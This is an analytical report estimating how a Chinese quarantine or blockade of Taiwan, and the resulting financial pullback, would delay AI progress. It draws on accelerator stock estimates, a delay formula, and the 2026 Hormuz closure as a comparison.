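American GDP fell by about 4% between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009. Chips were easy to get, and TSMC's sales in early 2009 were less than half their level a year earlier because its customers had cut their orders. Google cut its capital spending from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009, although it had plenty of cash. In 2010 it spent $4 billion.

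AI research seems to have continued without much trouble. In June 2009 a group at Princeton presented ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. In the same month, researchers at Stanford showed that graphics chips could train neural networks many times faster than ordinary processors. But AI was then mainly a university subject that needed little hardware, so its survival is weak evidence of how an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year would fare. Google's behavior is probably a better guide, and it suggests companies may cut computing investment sharply in a financial crisis even when they can afford to maintain it.

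In 2020 GDP fell more than twice as far, by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter, though it recovered much faster. Computing investment rose. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in its fiscal year to January 2021, partly because it had bought the networking company Mellanox. OpenAI published GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, in May 2020, but it had probably done most of the training before the lockdowns, so the release is only weak evidence that AI progress continued through the downturn. In November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins more accurately than any earlier system.

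The economy shrank in 2020 because people stopped traveling and eating out, but they used online services more than ever. Central banks kept credit cheap. Carmakers canceled chip orders that spring, and when they tried to order again, electronics companies had taken much of the capacity.

So computing investment grew only in the recession with the larger fall in GDP. Two cases can't establish a rule, and neither involved a cutoff of chips. But they are evidence against using the size of a recession to estimate a delay in AI. They also suggest that demand and credit matter a good deal, which is the best reason to take the economic damage seriously.

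### If investors pull back

The AI build-out now depends on borrowed money. In 2026 Amazon issued about $99 billion of debt and Alphabet, Google's parent, about $80 billion, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill runs bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, and those portfolios may hold some of this debt. He expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $200 billion more than they take in during 2027, and to cover their own spending again by 2029. A conflict in 2027 would therefore come when these companies most needed to borrow.

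Investors were nervous about AI spending even without a war. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A Taiwan crisis could therefore reduce AI investment more than the model used by Bloomberg Economics implies, as Bloomberg's analysts admit.

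CSIS's *Scared Strait* gives some idea of how investors might behave. Over about a year, the think tank ran closed-door exercises in which hedge funds, venture capitalists, pension funds, banks and multinational companies described how they would respond to scenarios ranging from an accidental collision to a full invasion.

The investors expected to stay fairly calm about events they had already planned for, including large Chinese exercises that looked temporary. But after a surprise, such as a collision between two fighter jets, hedge funds might sell large parts of their Chinese and Taiwanese holdings within hours, before anyone knew whether the crisis would grow. Even investors who expected it to end peacefully might sell, because selling late could cost them so much.

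The participants expected the rest of the economy to react more slowly, and financial distress to harm it substantially only if the crisis dragged on. Damage on the scale of the market losses would probably require a blockade, combat between American and Chinese forces, or something similar that cut supply chains or destroyed property.

These are statements about what people would do, and a real crisis might surprise them too. The exercises also appear from the text to have taken place before Taiwan's January 2024 election, and so before most of the borrowing for AI data centers. They dealt mainly with money invested in China and Taiwan. An investor who sells Chinese shares may well buy American bonds, and some of that money could end up with the technology companies.

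The largest companies could also pay for most of their spending without investors. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, which was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, by PYMNTS's count. Without loans or reserves, they would have had to cut that spending by about 14% as a group. The true cut would be larger, because they also pay dividends and repay debts, a recession would reduce their income, and Microsoft's surplus wouldn't help the others. AI companies without a profitable older business would be in more danger.

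A loss of funding would matter most in a short crisis that left the ports open, because in a long blockade AI companies could buy few accelerators even with ample money. They would still need money for salaries and electricity during the blockade, and for new orders once the ports reopened. GDP is also a poor guide to funding, because the first official estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, long after markets have reacted.

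### Better gauges

The most direct measure of a blockade's effect on AI is the number of accelerators that reach data centers. American trade statistics are a rough substitute. Epoch AI found that since mid-2023 the growth in American investment in computers has closely followed net imports of GPUs under customs codes 8471.50 and 8473.30, which cover processing units and computer parts. But these statistics are in dollars, and a shortage would raise the price of each accelerator, so the value of imports could hold up for a while even as the number of chips fell. Counts of chips shipped, adjusted for performance, would be better.

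Prices can mislead in another way. Goldman Sachs includes GPU rental prices and memory chip prices among the early signs of AI investment it tracks. High rental prices normally suggest strong demand and more investment to come, but in a blockade they would shoot up because nobody could get new chips.

The best measure of whether accelerators are running is the electric power that working data centers draw. A successful attack on the American grid would quickly reduce it, but might not affect accelerator deliveries. Construction spending and planned or completed capacity are less useful measures, because a finished building may still be waiting for its chips.

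The measure closest to AI progress is the computing power companies use for research, meaning experiments and training new models. Companies also use their accelerators to answer customers' requests, and in a shortage they could move some from one use to the other. A company might keep its research going for months with no new chips by limiting free access to its chatbot. Another company with the same number of accelerators might cut research first because it had to keep serving paying customers. Outsiders would find such shifts hard to see, since AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power.

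## How long the chips already installed would last

AI companies could keep using their installed accelerators during a blockade, because running them takes electricity, cooling and technicians but no regular deliveries from Taiwan. Oil is different because engines burn it, so a country that loses its oil imports runs short within weeks or months. In a blockade, AI companies would lose growth. Their computing power normally more than doubles every year, so the loss would gradually become serious.

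### The installed stock in 2026

Researchers usually count AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, such as Google's seventh-generation TPU, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

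The total grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT on newer Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 12 million in mid-2025, so the total in mid-2026 would be about 31 million. (The 17 million mentioned earlier is probably for late 2025.) These are estimates from revenue, prices and scattered company statements. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high estimate for an individual chip is usually about twice the low one.

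Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, but its growth rate tends to move toward that of sales, so 2.5 or 2.6 is a better guide to 2027. Sales may also have slowed between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

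Most of the installed chips are too far from Taiwan to be reached by a war confined to the Western Pacific. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google alone holding about a quarter.

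China would enter a cutoff with much less computing power than the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but warns that the estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten. The figure includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a war would presumably end the renting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay that its author calls mostly speculation, suggests that the larger American stock might be an advantage if both countries' fabs stopped working.

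### Chips on the way

Some of the chips sold are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI uses three months as its reference case. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, but chip designers may record a sale well before the data center's owner receives the chips.

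So after the ports closed, companies would probably keep bringing new accelerators online for about three months. But some of the chips counted as sold might never reach them. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, and several server manufacturers have factories in Taiwan. Servers there would be stuck on the island, along with the two months' worth of accelerators in packaging and testing.

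The chips on the way would postpone the shortage without making it any shorter. Suppose installation takes three months and a blockade lasts six, from January to the end of June. The last chips to leave before the blockade start work in March, and the first to leave after it start work in October, so computing power still doesn't grow for six months, from April to September. The delay would give companies a few months to decide which projects to keep.

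### Failures and old age

Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and most of the installed stock is much younger. The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's data total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2023, or 5% of the mid-2026 total. The data leave out Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024, so the true share is a little higher. If every chip sold before 2024 broke down during a blockade, the world would lose about as much computing power as it normally adds in a few weeks.

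Newer chips fail too. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it ran 16,384 H100s for 54 days and reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a GPU, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. The real rate is presumably lower, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults. Repairs would become harder in a long cutoff, since many spare parts also come from Asia, but technicians could take parts from other broken machines.

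Companies also retire chips that still work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers move on because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. In a cutoff, few newer chips would be available, so developers would keep using old ones. Age would therefore matter little in a one-year blockade but a good deal in a five-year war.

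### From lost growth to months of delay

If computing power grows by a factor *c* in a year, and algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given result by a factor *a*, developers can do *c* × *a* times as much as the year before. Suppose each further doubling of this product brings about the same amount of progress. Then a normal year's progress is ln *c* + ln *a*, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With *c*′ and *a*′ for the growth factors during the war:

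**share of normal progress kept = (ln *a*′ + ln *c*′) / (ln *a* + ln *c*)**

**delay = length of the cutoff × (1 − share kept)**

For *c*, we use the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. We set *a* to 3 because *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year.

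If a cutoff stops all growth in computing power, *c*′ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If algorithms keep improving at their normal rate, the share of normal progress kept is 1.10 / 2.71, or 41%. After a year, AI would be where it would otherwise have been after about five months, a delay of about seven months. If algorithmic progress also slows to half its normal rate, *a*′ is √3, or about 1.7. The share kept then falls to 20%, and the delay grows to nearly ten months.

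Even if 9% of accelerators failed during the year and nobody replaced them, the delay would grow by less than half a month. The uncertainty about *a* matters more. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a year's cutoff would delay progress by six to nine months, assuming algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

The delay given by the formula would stay constant only if growth returned to its normal rate afterwards. It could shrink if chipmakers came back with extra capacity and a backlog of orders. If fabs were damaged, it would keep growing after the fighting ended.

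### Which growth rate to use

A growth factor of 5 describes the largest training runs, which have grown faster than the stock of chips. Companies could do this by giving a bigger share of their machines to the largest run, or by letting it run longer. A cutoff acts on the stock, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the stock's own growth:

| Measure of computing power | Normal growth per year (*c*) | Delay from a one-year cutoff, algorithms unaffected | Delay if algorithmic progress halves |
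|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 | 7.1 months | 9.6 months |
| World stock, for running AI agents | 4.6 | 7.0 months | 9.5 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 | 6.7 months | 9.3 months |
| World stock, peak operations | 2.6 | 5.6 months | 8.8 months |

The figure of 4.6 for running AI agents comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and covers the same chips and the same year as the 2.6. *Data Insights* estimates how many requests the chips could handle at once when a model works through a long task. This depends on the size and speed of the memory, the connections between chips and support for less precise number formats, as well as on raw arithmetic speed. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s, a much bigger lead than it has in peak 8-bit operations. Developers also run models in large numbers during research, for instance to generate training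 data, so the higher figure has some bearing on AI progress as well as on serving customers.

There are reasons not to rely on it too much. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* notes that a GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated capacity in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Rubin, the next chip after the GB300, has only about 2.2 times its capacity.

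OpenAI's growth is probably the best guide to how fast a frontier developer will grow in the next year or two. The company reported 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a fourfold increase in computing power each year. But OpenAI can outgrow the world's stock of computing power only by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple every year while the total triples. Within five years they would use about 80%. After that, they could grow no faster than the stock.

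Changing *c* changes the delay by at most a month and a half, while halving algorithmic progress adds between two and a half and just over three months. The delay therefore depends more on how much research would slow than on exactly how fast the number of chips had been growing.

### Moving chips to the frontier

A *c*′ of 1 is too pessimistic for the leading AI companies if they can take computing power from other users. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running then. Most of the rest went to smaller AI developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

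If the five increased their combined computing power by half during a one-year cutoff, *c*′ would be 1.5. With a normal growth factor of 4 and no slowdown in algorithms, the delay would fall from 6.7 months to 4.7. They would need 57% of the stock instead of 38%.

AI companies already rent computing power to each other at this scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI), plus part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal did not increase the five companies' total, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI are both among the five. To increase it, the companies would have to outbid hospitals, banks and other cloud customers, or Google and Meta would have to take chips from the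 advertising businesses that pay for their research. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026, while Taiwan's ports were still open.

Companies can also get a one-time increase in computing power for research by moving chips away from serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, counting training as research. Cutting the customers' share from half to a quarter of the total would give research 50% more, as much as it would normally gain in three and a half months at fourfold annual growth. Stopping all service would double research computing power, equal to six months of growth, but would leave the company without income.

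How many chips a company would move from serving customers to research depends on how many customers it could lose without serious harm. Epoch AI considered a shortage likely even without a war, above all for agents that work with long texts, and expected it to push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper models. Those models are improving quickly, so a company could move users to them and free some chips for research without turning many people away. This would be harder if demand were already straining the company's capacity when the blockade began.

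Developers could make a third shift within research, by moving chips from experiments to large training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that developers use most of their research computing for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, and only a minority for the final training runs of models they publish. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have repeated it in little more than a week if all of them had run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Developers rarely disclose such figures now, and some later runs were probably larger. Record training runs could therefore keep growing well into a cutoff, but they would take chips from the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

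### Whether algorithms improve without more computing

The weakest assumption behind the seven-month estimate is that researchers find improvements as quickly with a fixed number of accelerators as with a growing one. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and those tests use many of the chips. Companies that use most of their research computing for experiments must think the results justify the computing used.

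*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, ties AI progress most closely to computing power. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Both time horizons and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on computing power also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, so would time horizons. If computing power stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too.

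The steady growth of both is weak evidence for this, because the number of AI researchers and their funding also grew over the same years. The proportion also describes long periods of constant growth in computing power. It may not hold in the first year after a sudden stop, when researchers still have all their existing machines and a stock of untested ideas.

A simple learning curve shows the difference. Suppose that algorithms improve with the total computing power ever spent on experiments, and that each doubling of this total brings the same percentage gain. In normal times the total quadruples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient. When the inflow of chips stops, experiments continue at their last rate. The total still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year:

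| Year of the cutoff | Growth in all experiments to date | Algorithmic progress (*a*′) | Delay added in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 times | 2.0 | 8.7 months |
| Second | 1.6 times | 1.4 | 10.2 months |
| Third | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 10.8 months |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't come from data on real research. They leave out the progress people could make by thinking harder about old results. They also leave out that some improvements help only in larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the efficiency gains they could explain were of this kind, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is still true, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might get less out of the good ideas they find. But the table's main implication, that the same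 cutoff does more harm in its second year than in its first, holds whenever new discoveries depend on accumulated experiments.

Other evidence suggests that research would be less affected. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stall if frontier computing power grows more slowly, partly because companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of it. But Epoch AI is describing a slowdown in which better chips still arrive, which is much milder than a blockade.

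Chinese developers already do AI research with a shortage of computing power. All of China's AI companies together may have had less than twice as much of it as OpenAI alone. Yet in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, and it scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. At least in this field, the shortage hasn't put Chinese developers years behind. But they can copy methods that others discovered, and a blockade of Taiwan would hit the companies that make the discoveries. China's stock of chips was also still growing.

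In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can make up for missing computing power. Research labor easily replaced computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly could in another, which took into account that experiments have to keep up with the size of frontier models. With data on so few companies, we can't tell which version is right.

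The answer may be changing, because AI models now do some of the research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Agents that write better code or choose experiments more carefully would get more out of each chip. But agents also run on AI chips, so in a shortage they would compete for chips with the experiments they were meant to improve.

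An *a*′ of about 2 seems a reasonable guess for the first year of a complete cutoff. The learning curve gives this value, and it lies between the two values in the worked example. With an *a*′ of 2, a one-year cutoff causes a delay of eight to nine months, depending on the growth rate used for computing power. If the leading companies could also increase their computing power by half by taking it over from other users, the delay would be a little under seven months.

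## A quarantine of a few weeks, and the 2026 Hormuz closure

The mildest of the conflicts is a quarantine that ends within weeks. China might inspect ships bound for Taiwan, citing new customs rules. Insurers would raise their prices or withdraw cover, and many ships would stay away without meeting a Chinese patrol. AI companies could get through this with little delay if Taiwan's fabs kept their power and finished chips could leave by air.

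### The "minor conflict" scenario

Greitens and colleagues examine a more violent "minor conflict", in which American warships escort merchant vessels through a Chinese quarantine. It takes place between 2026 and 2030 and begins with deadly clashes at sea and in the air. China's armed forces, rather than its coast guard, run the quarantine. The escorted ships get through without incident. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die, but nobody from any other country does. After several weeks both sides agree to de-escalate.

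This ending is an assumption, not a forecast. A German Marshall Fund podcast describes the ending differently, with American intervention forcing China to back down. The ending would affect what companies did next. Wright and Vest think companies might decide that a full war is too damaging for either side and so the risk is lower than before, or that China is willing to kill people over Taiwan and will try again. Wright and Vest expect most companies to lean toward the second view.

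### What would stop and what could continue

Heavy goods that travel by sea would stop first. The most urgent is natural gas, because Taiwan keeps only about 11 days' worth in reserve. TSMC alone uses almost 10% of the island's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. A quarantine that delayed gas tankers by more than a few days could therefore threaten chip production, even if China didn't block any chip shipments.

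Finished accelerators are light enough to ship by air. The world added about 19 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the year to mid-2026, or roughly 160,000 chips a week if each is worth 2.3 H100s. If a packed chip module weighs 5 kg, which is a guess, a week's production weighs 800 tonnes and would fit on eight large cargo planes. Complete servers weigh several times more per chip, but Taiwan could export only the chips and leave assembly to factories elsewhere. The memory that TSMC needs from South Korea could also arrive by air.

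Planes are also harder to inspect than ships. A coast guard can board a ship at sea, but China could stop a plane in flight only by forcing it to land or threatening to shoot it down, which would be hard to present as law enforcement.

Insurers and plane owners might still ground the flights. Wright and Vest warn that insurers could cancel war-risk cover for ships and aircraft before any escalation, prompting owners to move them out of China and Taiwan. Aircraft owners have reason to worry, because Russia seized more than 400 foreign-owned planes after invading Ukraine, at an estimated cost of $8 billion to the leasing industry. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Fox News (2026) that harassment and regulatory pressure could in time lead insurers, shipping firms and airlines to scale back around Taiwan even without a formal blockade. But a planeload of accelerators would be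 worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the chips' owner could afford a very high premium, and the American government could insure or charter the planes itself.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers a real case for comparison. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea exit from the Persian Gulf. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Iran immediately warned ships away, and on March 4 it declared the strait closed. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June were supposed to reopen the strait, but neither held for long, and fighting resumed in early July.

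Traffic had not recovered by November. British naval monitors counted 325 passages in a week, about 65% below the prewar level (Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*). Later that month, American naval data showed about 32 assisted crossings a day, compared with about 138 vessels a day in 2025 (Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026)). These counts are probably too low, because many ships switch off their transponders.

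In the days before the war, insurers raised the premium for a single passage from 0.125% of a ship's value to between 0.2% and 0.4%. By March 9, rates had gone up another four to six times within a week. *No power rationing required* (Shan and Khan, 2026) reported that Taiwan's three main container lines, Evergreen, Yang Ming and Wan Hai, had stopped taking cargo for the Gulf by March 3, the day before Iran's declaration.

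The cost of insurance can't explain the closure on its own, though. Insuring a $100 million tanker at 2% of its value would cost $2 million per passage, while a cargo of two million barrels was worth $200 million at $100 a barrel. Most ships stayed away even after the American government began offering help to insurers in early March. The passage was also dangerous. Between early July and November 10, the British monitors recorded 88 projectile strikes, and they think most attacks go unreported.

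In a quarantine without shooting, insurance would probably matter more, since the risk would be more financial than physical. Government guarantees might then bring back much of the traffic. If ships came under fire, even naval help might restore only a fraction of it, judging by the November figures. The escorts in the "minor conflict" succeed because the scenario assumes that nobody attacks the merchant ships.

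### Gas, helium and TSMC's output

The closure tested how Taiwan copes with a sudden loss of important supplies while its own ports stay open. Qatar provided a third of Taiwan's imported LNG in 2025, enough for about 16% of the island's electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a report for the French research institute Ifri. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's gas plants at Ras Laffan, cutting the country's LNG export capacity by about 17%, and repairs could take three to five years.

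Taiwan avoided a gas shortage because its state energy company, CPC, bought cargoes from Australia and the United States, including some originally meant for Japan and South Korea. Within days of the first attacks, the economy minister ruled out power rationing, and domestic supply was still stable in late July, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). But the replacement gas was expensive. The economy ministry expected CPC to pay about $6.5 billion extra for oil and gas by June or July, as Simorre notes, and the price of gas for power plants rose by 42% in April. The government kept electricity prices down, so the state companies absorbed the losses.

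Helium looked like a bigger risk for chips. Fabs use it for cooling and finding leaks, and nothing can replace it on a large scale. Qatar's share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases had grown from 46% to nearly 88% in four years (Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026)). The shutdown at Ras Laffan removed an estimated 27% to 30% of the world's helium supply (TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026)).

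Taiwan's fabs kept running, partly with helium from North America, although Tom's Hardware had warned in mid-March that the blockade was days away from crippling the island's chip industry. Taiwan's semiconductor association said its members began to face shortages in the third week of the war, TVBS News reported. Smaller chipmakers had to wait longer for helium and pay more for it, and some have no equipment to recycle it.

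TSMC's chief financial officer said in April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock (Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026)). TSMC also recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*. Earlier shortages, particularly one in 2021, had led it to expand this recycling.

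TSMC's results show no sign of lost production. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier and above the company's forecast, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Profit reached a record for the sixth quarter in a row (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)). Revenue can rise because of higher prices or newer products even if production falls, but sales would probably not have beaten the forecast seven months into the crisis if gas or helium had been seriously short. On this evidence, the Hormuz closure didn't delay AI by reducing the supply of chips.

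### Where the comparison fails

Taiwan got through the Hormuz closure because ships from other countries could still reach it. In a quarantine of Taiwan, an Australian gas tanker would face the same inspections as one from Qatar. A few weeks of quarantine could therefore damage TSMC more than nine months of fighting in the Gulf.

Oil and gas are also easier to replace than chips. Many countries sell them, governments hold reserves, and producers can use other routes. The data firm Kpler estimates that Middle Eastern oil exports in mid-October were above their prewar level, although less oil was passing through Hormuz. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that a company that changes chip suppliers may have to alter software and get its product recertified.

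No government keeps a strategic reserve of accelerators. Oil stays useful in storage, but an accelerator can't be used for research while it is stored, and a better chip will replace it within a year or two. An AI company that stored two months' worth of new chips would slow its own growth to protect itself from a later interruption.

But a chip shortage does less immediate harm than a fuel shortage, because installed accelerators keep running. In a quarantine of a few weeks, this probably matters more than the lack of substitutes for the chips.

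### The delay from four to eight weeks

The table applies the delay formula to quarantines of four and eight weeks. The normal growth rates used are fourfold a year for a leading AI company's computing power and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. On the same learning curve as before, algorithmic progress would slow only slightly, to about 95% of its normal rate over four weeks and 91% over eight.

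| Accelerators leaving Taiwan | Delay from four weeks | Delay from eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Half the normal number | 1.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Installing chips takes about three months, so companies would still be installing chips from before the quarantine when it ended. By then they would also know when deliveries would resume, and could plan around the gap.

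Most of the delay would be temporary if the fabs had kept working. TSMC would have up to eight weeks' worth of finished accelerators in storage, and its customers could fly them out as soon as the crisis ended. If data centers needed another eight weeks to install this backlog on top of normal deliveries, computing power would then reach the level it would have had without the crisis. The experiments researchers had missed would amount to less than a week of progress. A model due during the shortage might come out a month late, while one due a year later would be almost on time.

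If a lack of electricity or materials had stopped the fabs, there would be no such backlog. TSMC's packaging lines are already full, so it would have little spare capacity to catch up. The delay of two to five weeks would then last much longer, and it could grow if production took time to recover.

How investors and companies react might affect AI more than the missed deliveries. Wright and Vest expect even a minor conflict to increase pressure to move chip production out of Taiwan, despite the higher cost. The Hormuz closure prompted a similar response in energy. Taiwan's government proposed a supplementary budget of almost $20 billion, with nearly 70% for energy subsidies and investment (Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*). Taiwan's chip industry association also suggested a strategic helium reserve. Such precautions can help years later, as TSMC's helium recycling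 did.

They would do little to speed up AI in the first year, because new packaging lines take time to build. If larger orders somehow raised a company's growth in computing power from fourfold to 4.2-fold for a year, it would gain about one week of progress. If frightened investors reduced that growth to 3.5-fold, the company would lose almost three weeks. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* predicts that a quarantine would shake financial markets immediately, but that the effects would probably fade if a period of stability followed. How long a short quarantine delayed AI, from a few days to more than a month, could therefore depend on how quickly lenders regained confidence.

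## A full blockade lasting months

If China stopped all ships and planes for months, Taiwan's fabs would eventually have to shut down, even if they weren't attacked. AI companies would lose their supply of accelerators from TSMC before then, because it couldn't ship the ones it was still making. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely and expects one to end well within a year, so the first few months matter most.

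### How long the fuel would last

In 2024 Taiwan generated 47.2% of its electricity from natural gas and 31.1% from coal, according to *Maritime Protection of Taiwan’s Energy Vulnerability* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Taiwan shut its last working nuclear plant in May 2025, which made it more dependent on these imported fuels.

Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, a CSIS study of a blockade, modeled the Taiwanese economy week by week if nothing at all got through:

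| Fuel | Stock at the start | When its loss cuts the power supply | Electricity left, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 12 days | Week 3 | 73% |
| Coal | 45 days | Week 9 | 24% |
| Oil | 146 days | Week 21 | 17% |

Gas is hard to stockpile because it stays liquid only at about −162°C, and some of it constantly evaporates. In 2026 Taiwan still had only about 11 days' worth. Coal keeps for years in an open yard, so the coal stock largely determines how long the fabs could keep running. FDD estimates that it would last a few months, while an older CSIS study estimated less than two. Oil would last longest but do little for the grid, since power plants normally use only 1% of it.

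The government would first ask people to save electricity and then order them to. Cancian expects this to reduce demand by 9%. In his model, the fabs keep their full supply after the gas runs out, while most other manufacturing falls by half. Taiwan could do this with 73% of its normal electricity because TSMC uses only about 10%. Once the coal is gone, TSMC's normal consumption would be about two-fifths of the island's remaining electricity, when homes would have power for only 12 hours a day. Nearly all chip production stops in week 9.

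The real date could be earlier, because the model still includes the nuclear plant, which supplied about 6% of the island's electricity. The 73% figure also looks optimistic, given that gas alone generated almost half of the electricity in 2024. Power plants could reach it only by burning coal that normally goes to industry. In a variant with more gas, less coal and no nuclear power, most of the economy shuts down in week 7.

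If the government had stored two more weeks of fuel and rationed strictly from the start, chip production would not fall to half until week 12, and most of the economy would keep going until week 18.

### Materials that normally come by air

A shortage of materials never stops the fabs in Cancian's model. Chipmaking chemicals and gases aren't heavy or bulky, so he assumes that military planes, or civilian planes with special permission, could bring them in. Planes couldn't deliver these materials in a complete closure.

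TSMC publishes little about its stocks of materials, which probably vary a lot. Fabs use more nitrogen than any other gas, and nearby plants extract it from the air, so the supply should last as long as the electricity does. Helium has to come from abroad, though TSMC recycles most of what it uses. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs use to print circuits. It expires within months, which limits stockpiles. Some parts of etching machines wear out within weeks. Technicians could take replacements from other machines for a while, so output would probably decline gradually.

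TSMC kept working through the Hormuz closure, but that is weak evidence that it could do the same during a blockade, because only a few materials ran short and planes were still flying. A shortage of electricity seems likely to be the main limit on TSMC's production, but running out of a single chemical could stop it sooner.

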